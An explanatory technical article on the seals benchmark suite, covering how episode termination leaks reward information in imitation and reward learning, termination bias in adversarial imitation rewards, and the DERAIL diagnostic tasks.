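# seals: benchmark environments for reward learning and imitation learning

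## What seals tests, and how the end of an episode gives away the reward

seals, short for the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications, is an open-source set of simulated tasks for testing algorithms that learn from people what they should do. Adam Gleave, Pedro Freire, Steven Wang and Sam Toyer began it in 2020 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. HumanCompatibleAI, the centre's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, has held the repository since 14 January of that year. The seals user guide sorts the tasks into two families. Diagnostic tasks are small and test one ability each. Renovated environments are versions of popular benchmarks, among them the robot-control tasks that run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, altered so that they no longer reveal the reward by a side route.

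Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a programmer to write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. This works for games, but for many real tasks nobody can write down what people want, so researchers use human data instead. Reward learning infers a reward function from data such as demonstrations or comparisons and then trains on it. Imitation learning reproduces demonstrated behaviour, with or without an explicit reward function. The seals project calls both "specification learning". *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the diagnostic tasks, notes that researchers long tested such algorithms on the benchmarks of ordinary reinforcement learning. The experimenter hides the task's reward from the algorithm, supplies demonstrations, and uses the hidden reward to grade the result. But in many of these benchmarks, the moment a run stops reveals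 much of the reward.

### Terms and algorithms

A policy is the rule a learner uses to pick an action from what it observes. After each action, the environment produces a new observation and a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run from the starting state until the environment stops it. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and the horizon is the number of steps the episode lasts. Every episode has the same length if the horizon is fixed, while a variable horizon allows an episode to stop early when a termination condition holds, such as a robot falling over.

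Most benchmarks expose all this through Gym, a programming interface that OpenAI published. Its two main calls are "reset", which starts an episode, and "step", which takes an action and returns the observation, the reward, a "done" flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information. seals follows the same interface, and in August 2023 its maintainers moved it to Gymnasium, Gym's successor, which splits "done" into termination (a rule of the task ended the episode) and truncation (time ran out).

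Seven algorithms recur in work on the suite.

- Behavioural cloning (BC) is supervised learning: from a demonstrated state, predict the expert's action. Small errors carry the policy into states that no demonstration covers, and there the errors compound.
- DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the growing dataset.
- Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function R that makes the demonstrations likely, assuming that the demonstrator produces a whole trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp R(τ).
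- Maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adapts this to environments with chance in them. The demonstrator chooses each action knowing only the past, and so cannot choose to be lucky.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. The policy earns reward for steps that the discriminator takes to be the expert's, and the two train in alternation.
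- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) restructures the discriminator so that it yields a reward function usable elsewhere, for example after the environment's dynamics change.
- Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP) shows people pairs of short clips, fits a reward function to their choices, and trains a policy on it.

### One bit is enough

Someone has to write each termination condition by hand. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the episode stops when the pole falls. In MountainCar, where a weak engine must rock a car up a slope, it stops when the car reaches the top. According to the documentation of imitation, the companion library to seals, a learner can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

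Suppose the learner assigns the same reward c to every step, so that an episode of T steps returns cT. If c is positive, the best policy makes T as large as possible, which in CartPole means keeping the pole up. If c is negative, the best policy makes T as small as possible, which in MountainCar means reaching the top of the hill quickly. The size of c makes no difference. In both environments, the policy scores like an expert even though the learned reward contains no information about the pole's angle or the hill.

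The robot tasks leak reward information in the same way. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the torso height or body angle leaves a fixed range (*FaST*, 2026). A learner that prefers long episodes can therefore learn from this rule that staying upright is good, although the demonstrations were supposed to teach this. Gym's information dictionary is a smaller leak. It records whether an episode ended by timeout and, in some robotics tasks, includes a success flag (Amanda Dsouza, *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, 2022).

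Dsouza also tested how well a learner could do with the leak alone. She removed the expert's half of GAIL's discriminator loss, so training used no demonstrations and the discriminator learned to give every input the same negative reward. In several mazes, which the learner saw only as pixels, this version quickly learned to reach the goal, while the baseline, a form of GAIL that used demonstrations, failed. Dsouza suspects that matching the expert interfered with the leaked signal. The runs used only three random seeds, so the baseline's failure is weaker evidence than the success of the learner without expert data.

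The trick failed for Dsouza's learner in a grid where the episode ends either at the goal or in lava, because no single reward sign separates the good ending from the bad one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) sketches a theoretical argument for why the usual reward functions fail in goal-reaching tasks with several terminal states. The one-bit claim applies only to tasks whose early endings are all good or all bad, such as CartPole, MountainCar and the MuJoCo tasks in which a robot can fall.

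### Rewards with a built-in preference for long or short episodes

The reward leak is a property of the environment. Termination bias is a second fault, in the algorithm, which tends to prolong episodes or cut them short regardless of what the demonstrations show. Dsouza's maze learner depended on both faults: the episode's ending was informative, and the sign of the reward happened to suit it.

Let D be the discriminator's probability that a given step is the expert's. Some papers, including the original GAIL paper, use D for the opposite probability, which flips the formulas. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which is equivalent to giving zero reward for every step that would have followed. Whether the agent gains by ending an episode early depends on the rewards it would otherwise receive. Three formulas for computing the reward from D are common, and the table gives the return under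 each when D = 0.5 at every step, using natural logarithms and no discounting.

| Reward per step | Possible sign | Value at D = 0.5 | Stand for 1,000 steps | Fall at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | 0.693 | 693 | 69 |
| log D | always negative | −0.693 | −693 | −69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 carries no information about the expert. But if episodes end when the robot falls, the reward −log(1 − D) still gives a robot that stands for 1,000 steps ten times the return of one that falls at step 100, so a reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to stand. With log D, the reward is negative at every step, so the robot learns to fall as soon as it can. If every episode instead lasts 1,000 steps, the robot that falls still receives 0.693 for each of the 900 steps it spends on the ground under the first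 reward. Both robots then have a return of 693, and the false signal disappears. Discounting weakens the effect in variable-horizon episodes but doesn't remove it. At a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth about 69 and falling about 44.

Real discriminators come close to this state. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop game, reports a GAIL run whose discriminator had a loss of about 0.68, against 0.693 for pure guessing, and an accuracy of 55–60%. The policy played badly. The discriminator's outputs still ranked positions correctly by how close the playing peg was to the ball, but the differences between them were so small that a constant offset could easily outweigh them.

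The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative. At D = 0.5 it is zero, so the learner has no incentive to end the episode early or prolong it. Early in training, though, the discriminator can easily distinguish an unskilled learner from the expert. At D = 0.1 the reward is about −2.2 a step, and the learner can avoid further penalties by ending the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that learners trained with AIRL's reward commonly finish episodes early for this reason instead of imitating the expert.

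The same paper shows that the reward −log(1 − D) can favor a detour over the expert's route even when the discriminator is ideal. Suppose a world has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while a looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the step into the goal a D of 2/3, and the backward step, which the expert never takes, a D of 0. The rewards are then 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms; the conclusion is the same.) At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's return is 1.78 and the looping policy's is 2.44. The expert's return would be higher only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 0.022. The looping policy scores higher because each extra lap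 adds positive reward and no step has a negative reward.

### Paying for the state after the end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, learns a value for the end of an episode instead of treating it as zero. After every true ending, in both the expert's demonstrations and the learner's own episodes, DAC adds an absorbing state, which the learner never leaves once it has entered. The discriminator scores this state like any other. The state vector gets one extra entry, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other entries are set to zero in the absorbing state. The return from the last real step is then that step's reward plus (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) times the learned reward of the absorbing state, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the sum in parentheses is 99.

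So if the expert's episodes end at a goal, the discriminator learns that ending is expert-like, and reaching the goal becomes worth 99 steps of good reward. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state turns up only in the learner's data and earns a poor reward. A discriminator that knows nothing now pays the fallen robot and the standing robot alike, just as under a fixed horizon. (DAC also reuses old experience to cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten, but that has no bearing on termination.)

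According to the imitation documentation, GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. The documentation cites "Figure 5 of Kostrikov et al (2021)", but the figure is in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, which appeared in 2018, and the result is narrower than the documentation suggests. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator at 0.5 for every input, used −log(1 − D) as the reward, and trained a policy on Hopper alone. This amounts to reinforcement learning on a constant positive reward, with no adversarial training. The policy reached a return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. Hopper's own reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays up, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot would earn about the same return by standing still. Dsouza tried several constant rewards in her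 own, mostly pixel-based, tasks and could not reproduce the effect. The Hopper result demonstrates that the bias exists but is a poor guide to its size in general.

The evidence for tasks in which speed matters comes from a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People supplied 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. The learner failed completely when it used the reward −log(1 − D) without an absorbing state, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

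*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) later reported a much larger test, which trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying some fifty design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes could end early, and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward functions without an absorbing state, but the advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was used. Orsini and colleagues conclude that reward bias, more than imitation of the expert, had been driving much of the learning. This is the strongest evidence that termination bias can distort a published comparison, because the ranking of reward functions depended on whether an absorbing state was used, which many papers do not mention.

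Dsouza describes the absorbing state as a way to plug the reward leak. According to the imitation documentation, the correction only ensures that all algorithms can exploit the leak equally. The documentation's account is more accurate, because under DAC the designer still decides when the episode ends, and the extra entry in the state vector marks that ending. To do well on Hopper, the discriminator only has to detect that the expert never enters the absorbing state. It doesn't have to learn from the demonstrations that torso height matters. Learning this single distinction from data is better than having it built into a formula, but it shows little about how the algorithm would perform where no one has marked the failures in advance.

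### For and against fixed horizons

The imitation documentation therefore recommends evaluating these algorithms only in fixed-horizon environments, and by default the library blocks training GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP in any other kind. BC and DAgger are exempt because they learn from single steps, without information about where an episode ends. The practice predates seals. Christiano and colleagues, who introduced DRLHP in 2017, removed variable-length episodes so that "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do". Theory also supports using fixed horizons, because, as Orsini and colleagues note, the discriminator rewards correspond to proper measures of distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's assuming that all episodes have the same length.

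The main drawback of fixed-length episodes is wasted computing time. In the worked example above, the robot that falls at step 100 spends nine tenths of the episode on the ground and learns very little from those steps. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animal bodies to follow recorded movements, ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording, to avoid collecting data in states from which it cannot recover. A fixed horizon can also leave part of a task unclear. Dsouza asks what the right action is for the steps that remain after the learner reaches the goal.

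The documentation allows an exception where the stopping rule is trivial and the target behaviour is complex. Its example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in a test that stops if the robot falls over. Knowing that falling is bad helps, but leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. In such cases, the documentation asks researchers to disclose this side channel.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Someone who wants a working robot has good reason to use any information the stopping rule provides, but anyone comparing how well algorithms learn from people has to remove that information, or at least measure how much it helps.

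### Termination in papers from 2025 and 2026

Termination bias is still a problem. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports policies that learned to end episodes early because the training objective summed costs over the states they visited. In the paper's example, every state except success costs 10. A demonstration that succeeds after four such states costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a policy that fails in its third state costs only 30, so minimizing the total cost favors failure. The paper's remedy is to pad the trajectories.

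Robotics teams mostly handle the sign of the reward by hand. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival reward to keep the robot from trying to end episodes early at the start of training, and *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant bonus at every step for a similar reason. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) keeps its imitation reward from going below zero, so the policy can never avoid negative reward by stopping early. In each case the designers already know that longer episodes are better and design the reward accordingly. These projects write their imitation rewards by hand instead of learning them with a discriminator, so they are relevant to the bias but not to the leak.

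*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that learn from a human supervisor's emergency stops. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a policy for the game Lunar Lander with an added reward of exactly zero, which should have left it unchanged, but they treated each emergency stop as a termination. The policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They fix this by treating the stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the learner still counts the estimated value of the state it would have continued from.

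*Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows how much information the end of an episode can carry. It trains policies to reach goals without failing, and their only safety signal is one bit marking that an episode ended in failure. That bit is enough to improve both survival and goal-reaching across navigation and locomotion tasks. The signal is part of the paper's stated problem, but in a benchmark that claims to measure learning from demonstrations, the same bit would be unacknowledged help.

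Researchers who compare adversarial imitation algorithms now usually fix the episode length, but not always. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better ways of turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They ran the MuJoCo tasks with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, which they say follows earlier work. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, they kept variable episodes because fixing the length "significantly degraded performance". They ran their search on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders, where a player who survives longer can score more. The best of the four standard rewards they started from was GAIL's −log(1 − D), the only one that is always positive. That reward may suit the game, but survival bias would produce the same result, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart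 when episodes vary in length.

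## How seals rebuilds standard control tasks and Atari games

The seals user guide gives two rules for adapting benchmarks. The first is to remove anything that leaks information about the reward, such as the end of an episode or a score on the screen. The second is to include in the observation everything needed to compute the reward. Both rules are meant to make the learner find out from people which facts matter, which it can do only if it can observe those facts.

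According to the imitation documentation, most variable-horizon tasks are easy to convert to a fixed length. The conversion takes little code, but the designer has to decide what happens after the point where the original episode would have ended, and that decision differs between groups of tasks.

| Tasks | After the original stopping point | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid | The simulation carries on with the robot on the ground | Position added to the observation |
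| HalfCheetah, Swimmer | The original never stops early | Position added to the observation |
| CartPole | The simulation carries on with the pole down | Wider range of possible observations |
| MountainCar | The last observation repeats, with zero reward | None |
| Atari games | A new game starts | Black boxes over the score in seven games |

### The MuJoCo robots

*IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the companion library, describes the seals robots as standard Gym environments with altered settings. Hopper, Ant and Walker2d no longer stop when the robot is "unhealthy", Gym's term for a robot that has fallen or otherwise left its permitted range. HalfCheetah and Swimmer never stopped for this reason, so their only change is that the observation always includes the robot's position.

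Position matters because the robots earn reward for moving forward, which the simulator computes from the change in position. In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, each action lasts 0.05 seconds. The reward is the distance moved divided by 0.05, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques on the six joints. If the cheetah moves from x = 2.00 to x = 2.15 with every torque at 0.5, the forward reward is 0.15/0.05 = 3, the control cost is 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the total is 2.85. Repeating this calculation requires the action and both values of x, but the default observation omits x. It contains 17 numbers, 8 for heights and angles and 9 for velocities. The seals version adds x, which makes 18. Humanoid can move in two horizontal directions, so the same setting adds both x and y.

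The 17 numbers include the cheetah's forward velocity, so a learned reward could come close to the true reward without x. It could not match it exactly, because the observation gives the velocity at the end of the step, while the reward depends on the average velocity over five frames of simulated physics. The two differ whenever the body speeds up or slows down within a step. Adding x therefore probably improves the learned reward only modestly in HalfCheetah, but it lets the experimenter rule out a missing input as the cause if the learned reward is wrong.

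Including the x position in observations can make learning harder. Gymnasium describes leaving position out as a possible "inductive bias to induce position-agnostic behavior in policies". A good stride at 5 metres is also a good stride at 140 metres, but a policy that receives x has to learn to ignore it. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 simulated seconds, so a cheetah running at 3 metres a second finishes 150 metres from where it began. If the learner outruns its demonstrator, it reaches values of x that no demonstration contains. A discriminator can also use x alone to distinguish the learner from the expert early in training, when the unskilled learner stays near the start and most of the expert's data come from much further along. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by giving x to the reward model and withholding it from the policy.

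### CartPole and MountainCar

In the seals version of CartPole, the simulation continues after the pole falls. Each step earns 1 if the cart and pole are within the original limits and 0 otherwise. The observation range in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* only includes angles up to about 0.419 radians (24 degrees). A fallen pole soon exceeds that, so the seals version has to declare a wider range.

MountainCar cannot simply continue after the car reaches the goal, because its reward is −1 for every step until then. Instead, seals uses AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper, which wraps the original task and replaces its ending with an absorbing state. By default, the wrapper gives zero reward in that state and repeats the last real observation. One helper function builds a Gym task without its usual time limit, and another looks up that limit so that a new one can be applied outside the wrapper. The limit for Gymnasium's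 *Mountain Car* is 200 steps.

The table follows two cars through a 200-step episode under these settings.

| Step | Car that reaches the goal at step 120 | Car that never reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 | The same |
| 1–119 | Reward −1 each; total −119 | Reward −1 each; total −119 |
| 120 | The original task signals the end. The wrapper hides the signal, saves the observation and passes on the reward of −1; total −120 | Reward −1; total −120 |
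| 121–200 | The wrapper ignores the action, repeats the saved observation and gives 0; total −120 | Reward −1 each; total −200 |

Each car's return is the same as in ordinary MountainCar, so the hidden reward still gives the same ranking of policies. Only the episode length has changed. A constant reward of c per step now gives either car a return of 200c, so it no longer favors one car over the other, whether c is positive or negative.

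A published result supports this reading of the settings. The agent in HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing seals/MountainCar-v0*, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, has a mean return of −97.00. If each step after the goal still gave a reward of −1, every 200-step run would return −200.

The absorbing state repeats the car's last observation, including its velocity on arrival, so for 80 steps of the successful run above, the data show a car that has a speed but does not move. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also gives MountainCar a fixed horizon, but sets its absorbing state to position 0.5 and zero velocity. The seals wrapper has an option for a fixed observation of this kind. With the default, 40% of the steps in the successful run are copies of one observation, which makes the goal easy to pick out. The learner still has to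 pick it out from the demonstrations, because seals does not add an entry to the observation to mark the ending, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does.

The wrapper also affects which reward models can fit the reward. Steps 120 and 121 lead to the same observation, but the first earns −1 and the second earns 0, so a model that takes only the state after the step as input cannot fit both. A model that takes the state before the step can, because the reward is −1 if the car was short of the goal and 0 if it was already there.

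### Atari: joining games and hiding the score

When an Atari game ends, the suite's AutoResetWrapper hides the "done" flag and starts another game, so one constant-length episode may contain several games. The programmer gives MaskScoreWrapper a list of rectangles that contain the score or other clues to the reward, such as a count of enemy ships, and the wrapper blacks them out in every observation.

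Both ideas are older than seals. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) replaced the score with a black background and withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of a game, which turned play into one continuous episode. When it used simulated feedback instead of human judgements, it also replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game but Pong, and the agent had to learn this penalty. AutoResetWrapper adds no such penalty by default, so a player that loses misses out only on the points it would otherwise have gone on to score. A player that scores quickly but dies often can therefore look better over a fixed number of steps than over a single game.

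*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) provides evidence that learners use the score. The researchers trained reward models on Atari screens with the score showing, then covered parts of the image to see which pixels affected the output. In Seaquest, the model could predict reward by checking whether the score's pixels changed, without reading the digits. In Breakout, the model responded to the ball. When the researchers removed the score, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became very noisy.

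The damage to behaviour was smaller than the damage to the reward model. A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still did about as well on the true reward as one trained with the score visible. The researchers still recommend removing the score when testing reward learning, and the Seaquest result is a good reason to do so. A reward model that relies on the score may do well on the benchmark without having learned anything about submarines or divers, and it would be impossible to tell from the policy's return alone.

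### The argument over the visible reset

A game with n actions has n + 1 observations, because the last action leads to a final screen on which nobody acts. Gym returns only one observation per action, so when AutoResetWrapper starts a new game within the same episode, it can't return both the final screen of the old game and the first screen of the new one. It originally dropped the final screen, so the learner saw the last action of one game lead directly to the first screen of the next.

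In pull request 69 of the seals repository, *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, PavelCz (2022) pointed out that this jump can itself reveal the reward. PavelCz's example is CoinRun, a platform game that gives its reward at the end of a level. If the screen jumps on the rewarded step, a reward model can learn to recognise jumps. The jump reveals less if some levels end without a reward, because it then no longer guarantees one. It should also reveal less in Atari games that award points throughout play.

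PavelCz solved this by adding a step. The last action now leads to the real final screen and its reward. On the next step, the wrapper ignores the agent's action, resets the game and returns the opening screen with a reward of zero. The jump is still visible but no longer coincides with a reward from the game.

Juan Rocamonde, who reviewed the change, doubted that it improved much in principle. Under the old method, the learner learned that an action leads from the end of one game to the start of another, which is false. With the padding step, it learns the same thing one step later. The real gain is that the final screen stays in the data. Rocamonde also objected to the fixed reward of zero, which is not neutral under every reward function. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, for instance, the padding step would be the only one without a penalty. PavelCz accepted both points, suggested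 treating the wrapped and original tasks as separate environments, and made the padding reward adjustable.

The maintainers merged the change on 20 January 2023 but kept the old behaviour as the default. Rocamonde preferred this because a new default could break existing code and would have required checks on the imitation library. PavelCz, who had wanted padding to be the default, agreed. The default AutoResetWrapper is therefore the version that its critic considered leakier, though it still leaks much less than an ordinary episode ending because the episode length stays constant.

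### Leaks that remain

Atari is the least finished part of the suite. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists score masking for seven games, and the project description, seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, notes that most of the Atari environments still show the score. It claims removal of side channels only for the MuJoCo tasks. For the other Atari games, a researcher must either find the score's coordinates and apply MaskScoreWrapper by hand or accept the problem found in Seaquest.

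A smaller gap is that a learning algorithm could reconstruct the endings that the wrappers hide from Gym's information dictionary, though most algorithms never use it. In its default mode, AutoResetWrapper stores the discarded final screen there under the name "terminal_observation", which appears only when a game has just ended. AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper returns an empty dictionary in the absorbing state.

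Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's issue list from around October 2024, includes an open issue called "Variable Horizon in seals/CartPole". The issue was probably still open in June 2025, because Ecosyste.ms then counted seven open items, the same number as in the earlier list, and recorded no code changes since September 2023. The title suggests that some episodes ended early, but it doesn't establish a fault in seals, since the problem may be in the user's own setup.

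The published scores don't show whether a fall ends the episode in seals/CartPole-v0. The agent in Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing seals/CartPole-v0* scored 500 with no variation, but a perfect player would score 500 in a 500-step episode either way. A better test is to run a policy that drops the pole and check whether any episode stops before 500 steps.

Another open issue in the same list proposes replacing AutoResetWrapper with a "HideTerminationWrapper".

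### Whether the altered task measures the same thing

Changing how a task ends can also change how hard it is, apart from any leak. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested this on Hopper in *Can we hop in general?*, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They compared the standard Gym task, the Gym task without early termination, and the Hopper task in DeepMind's Control Suite, another set of benchmarks. The DeepMind version never ends early either, but its robot has an extra joint and its reward stays between 0 and 1 at each step.

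Algorithms that did well on Gym's Hopper often failed on DeepMind's. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns directly from experience, solved the Gym task but did poorly on DeepMind's. MBPO and ALM, which also learn to predict the environment, matched or beat SAC on Gym but received no reward on DeepMind's version, so the ranking of the algorithms depended on which Hopper the researchers chose.

The comparison closest to seals is between the two Gym versions of Hopper, which differ only in whether episodes can end early. SAC and ALM earned similar returns on both, and only MBPO did worse without early termination, so removing it left Hopper about as hard as before for two of the three algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination does not explain most of the gap between Gym and DeepMind, so that gap is weak evidence against renovated tasks. The seals version also adds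 position to the observation, which this experiment did not test.

MBPO's result still matters for anyone using the suite, because GAIL, AIRL and preference learning all contain a reinforcement learning algorithm. If that algorithm handles long stretches on the ground poorly, the whole method will score badly even when its learned reward is good. Training the same algorithm on the true reward in the same seals environment would show whether the algorithm or the learned reward caused the low score.

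Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and instead learns a set of "skills" that a discriminator can tell apart. In the original work, DIAYN learned a variety of moving behaviours on a Hopper with early termination, which ends the episode when the robot falls. On DeepMind's Hopper it learned to fall into different static poses, which are easy to tell apart and no longer end the episode. The robot and the benchmark changed along with the termination rule, so the experiment does not isolate the cause, but the rule plausibly explains some of the behaviour that readers would have credited to the algorithm.

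Because the stopping rule can matter this much, returns on seals/Hopper are not comparable with published returns on Gym's Hopper, even though the robot is the same. Researchers who switch to the seals version have to rerun the baselines on it.

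## The diagnostic tasks and what they showed about common algorithms

The return on a task like Hopper doesn't show which part of a learning method failed. The diagnostic tasks are small enough to narrow this down. Pedro Freire, Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Stuart Russell presented them in December 2020 at the NeurIPS Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop, in a paper called DERAIL (Diagnostic Environments for Reward And Imitation Learning).

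The diagnostic tasks follow three criteria. Isolation means that each task tests for a single ability, such as coping with noise, or for the absence of a single known fault. Parsimony means that each task is as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on it and researchers can repeat runs enough times to average out chance variation. Coverage means that the suite as a whole is broad enough that passing every task gives confidence in an algorithm's performance on general tasks.

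The official list, seals' *Diagnostic Tasks*, has nine entries. EarlyTerm and InitShift each consist of a pair of environments.

| Task | What the agent does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Takes a sure route to a goal or gambles on a shortcut | Handling of chance |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm- | Stays in a loop or leaves it, at +1 or −1 a step | Termination bias |
| NoisyObs | Walks to the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and stays there, observing its two coordinates and 20 random numbers | Ignoring irrelevant inputs |
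| Branching | Makes ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
| Parabola | Moves sideways at a fixed speed and adjusts its height to follow a random curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Receives 50 numbers and picks the half with the larger sum | Inputs with many dimensions |
| InitShift | Walks down a small tree from a different start than the expert's | A change between demonstration and use |
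| ProcGoal | Walks to a goal ten steps away, from a random place on a large grid | Generalising to unseen positions |
| Sort | Sorts four random numbers by swapping pairs | Learning a rule that needs comparisons |

### The experiment

Freire and colleagues tested BC, GAIL, AIRL, DRLHP and both maximum-entropy methods, some of them in several implementations. As a baseline, they trained PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the true reward. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with each of 15 random seeds. They used open-source code, did no tuning and kept most settings at their defaults, so a low score may reflect an unsuitable default rather than a flaw in the algorithm itself.

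All the data came from programs rather than people. In the discrete tasks, the demonstrations recorded the behaviour of an exactly computed optimal policy. In the others, they came from an expert policy written by hand. For preference learning, a program compared clips using the true reward. Each algorithm received as many steps of expert data as it took in training. In Branching, where an episode lasts ten steps and only one path succeeds, that comes to 50,000 copies of the same demonstration.

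The score is the normalised return, (J − J_random)/(J_expert − J_random), where J is the learned policy's average return. A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

### RiskyPath: who controls the coin?

In RiskyPath, the agent starts in state s0 and has five steps. The safe route goes through s1 to the goal, s2, where the reward is 1 per step. The shortcut leads straight to s2 half the time and otherwise to s3, where the reward is −100 per step. The agent cannot leave s2 or s3. If the reward depends on the state in which the agent acts, the safe route has a return of 3, while the shortcut has a return of either 4 or −400, averaging −198.

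Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning weights each trajectory by exp R(τ). Under the true reward, this makes a lucky trajectory e⁴/e³, or about 2.7, times as likely as a safe one, while the disastrous trajectory has a weight of exp(−400), which is practically zero. The model would be right for a demonstrator who could choose the outcome of the shortcut. A real expert can only choose whether to take it, and takes the safe route because the shortcut might end in disaster. An algorithm that treats the outcome as a choice can conclude that the reward favors the shortcut.

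Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fault to the quantity that the method maximizes. Among all the models that fit the demonstrations, it picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A trajectory's entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(trajectory) = H(the environment's responses) + H(the agent's choices)

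The non-causal maximum entropy method counts the environment's part of the entropy as well as the agent's, so it tends to favor actions with uncertain results. A fair coin toss adds log 2, or 0.693, to the environment's part, however bad one of its outcomes is. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the causal version in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for settings that reveal information step by step. It maximizes only the agent's part. The two methods are equivalent when the environment involves no chance, because its part of the entropy is then zero, so a benchmark needs chance events to expose the fault.

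As the theory predicted, the ordinary maximum-entropy method scored poorly on RiskyPath and the causal one scored well. The other algorithms did not have this problem because they evaluate single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

The paper's appendix, which specifies the tasks formally, differs from the main text by having the shortcut lead to s1 or s2. The shortcut would then carry no risk, so an expert would take it, and a method biased toward gambles should have succeeded. That method failed in the experiment, which fits the main text's version. The appendix also omits the minus sign from Parabola's reward, so the agent would be rewarded for missing the curve.

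### EarlyTerm: the same fault with both signs

EarlyTerm adapts Kostrikov and colleagues' example of how termination bias arises. Every action in state 0 takes the agent to state 1. From there it can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts ten steps. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm-, so the best policy is to avoid state 2 in EarlyTerm+ and to reach it as soon as possible in EarlyTerm-.

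A random policy reaches the fork every second step and leaves half the time. Its average episode therefore lasts 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 3.875 steps, which determines the scores.

| Policy | Average steps | Return in EarlyTerm+ | Score | Return in EarlyTerm- | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 2 | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |
| Random | 3.875 | 3.875 | 0 | −3.875 | 0 |
| Stay throughout | 10 | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27 |

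The bottom-right figure comes from (−10 + 3.875)/(−2 + 3.875). It agrees with Freire and colleagues' remark that poor policies could score below −3 on EarlyTerm-, which is why they cut off negative scores there at −1. The sizes of the failures therefore can't be compared between the two tasks. Always leaving lowers the score only a little in EarlyTerm+ because a random policy also leaves early.

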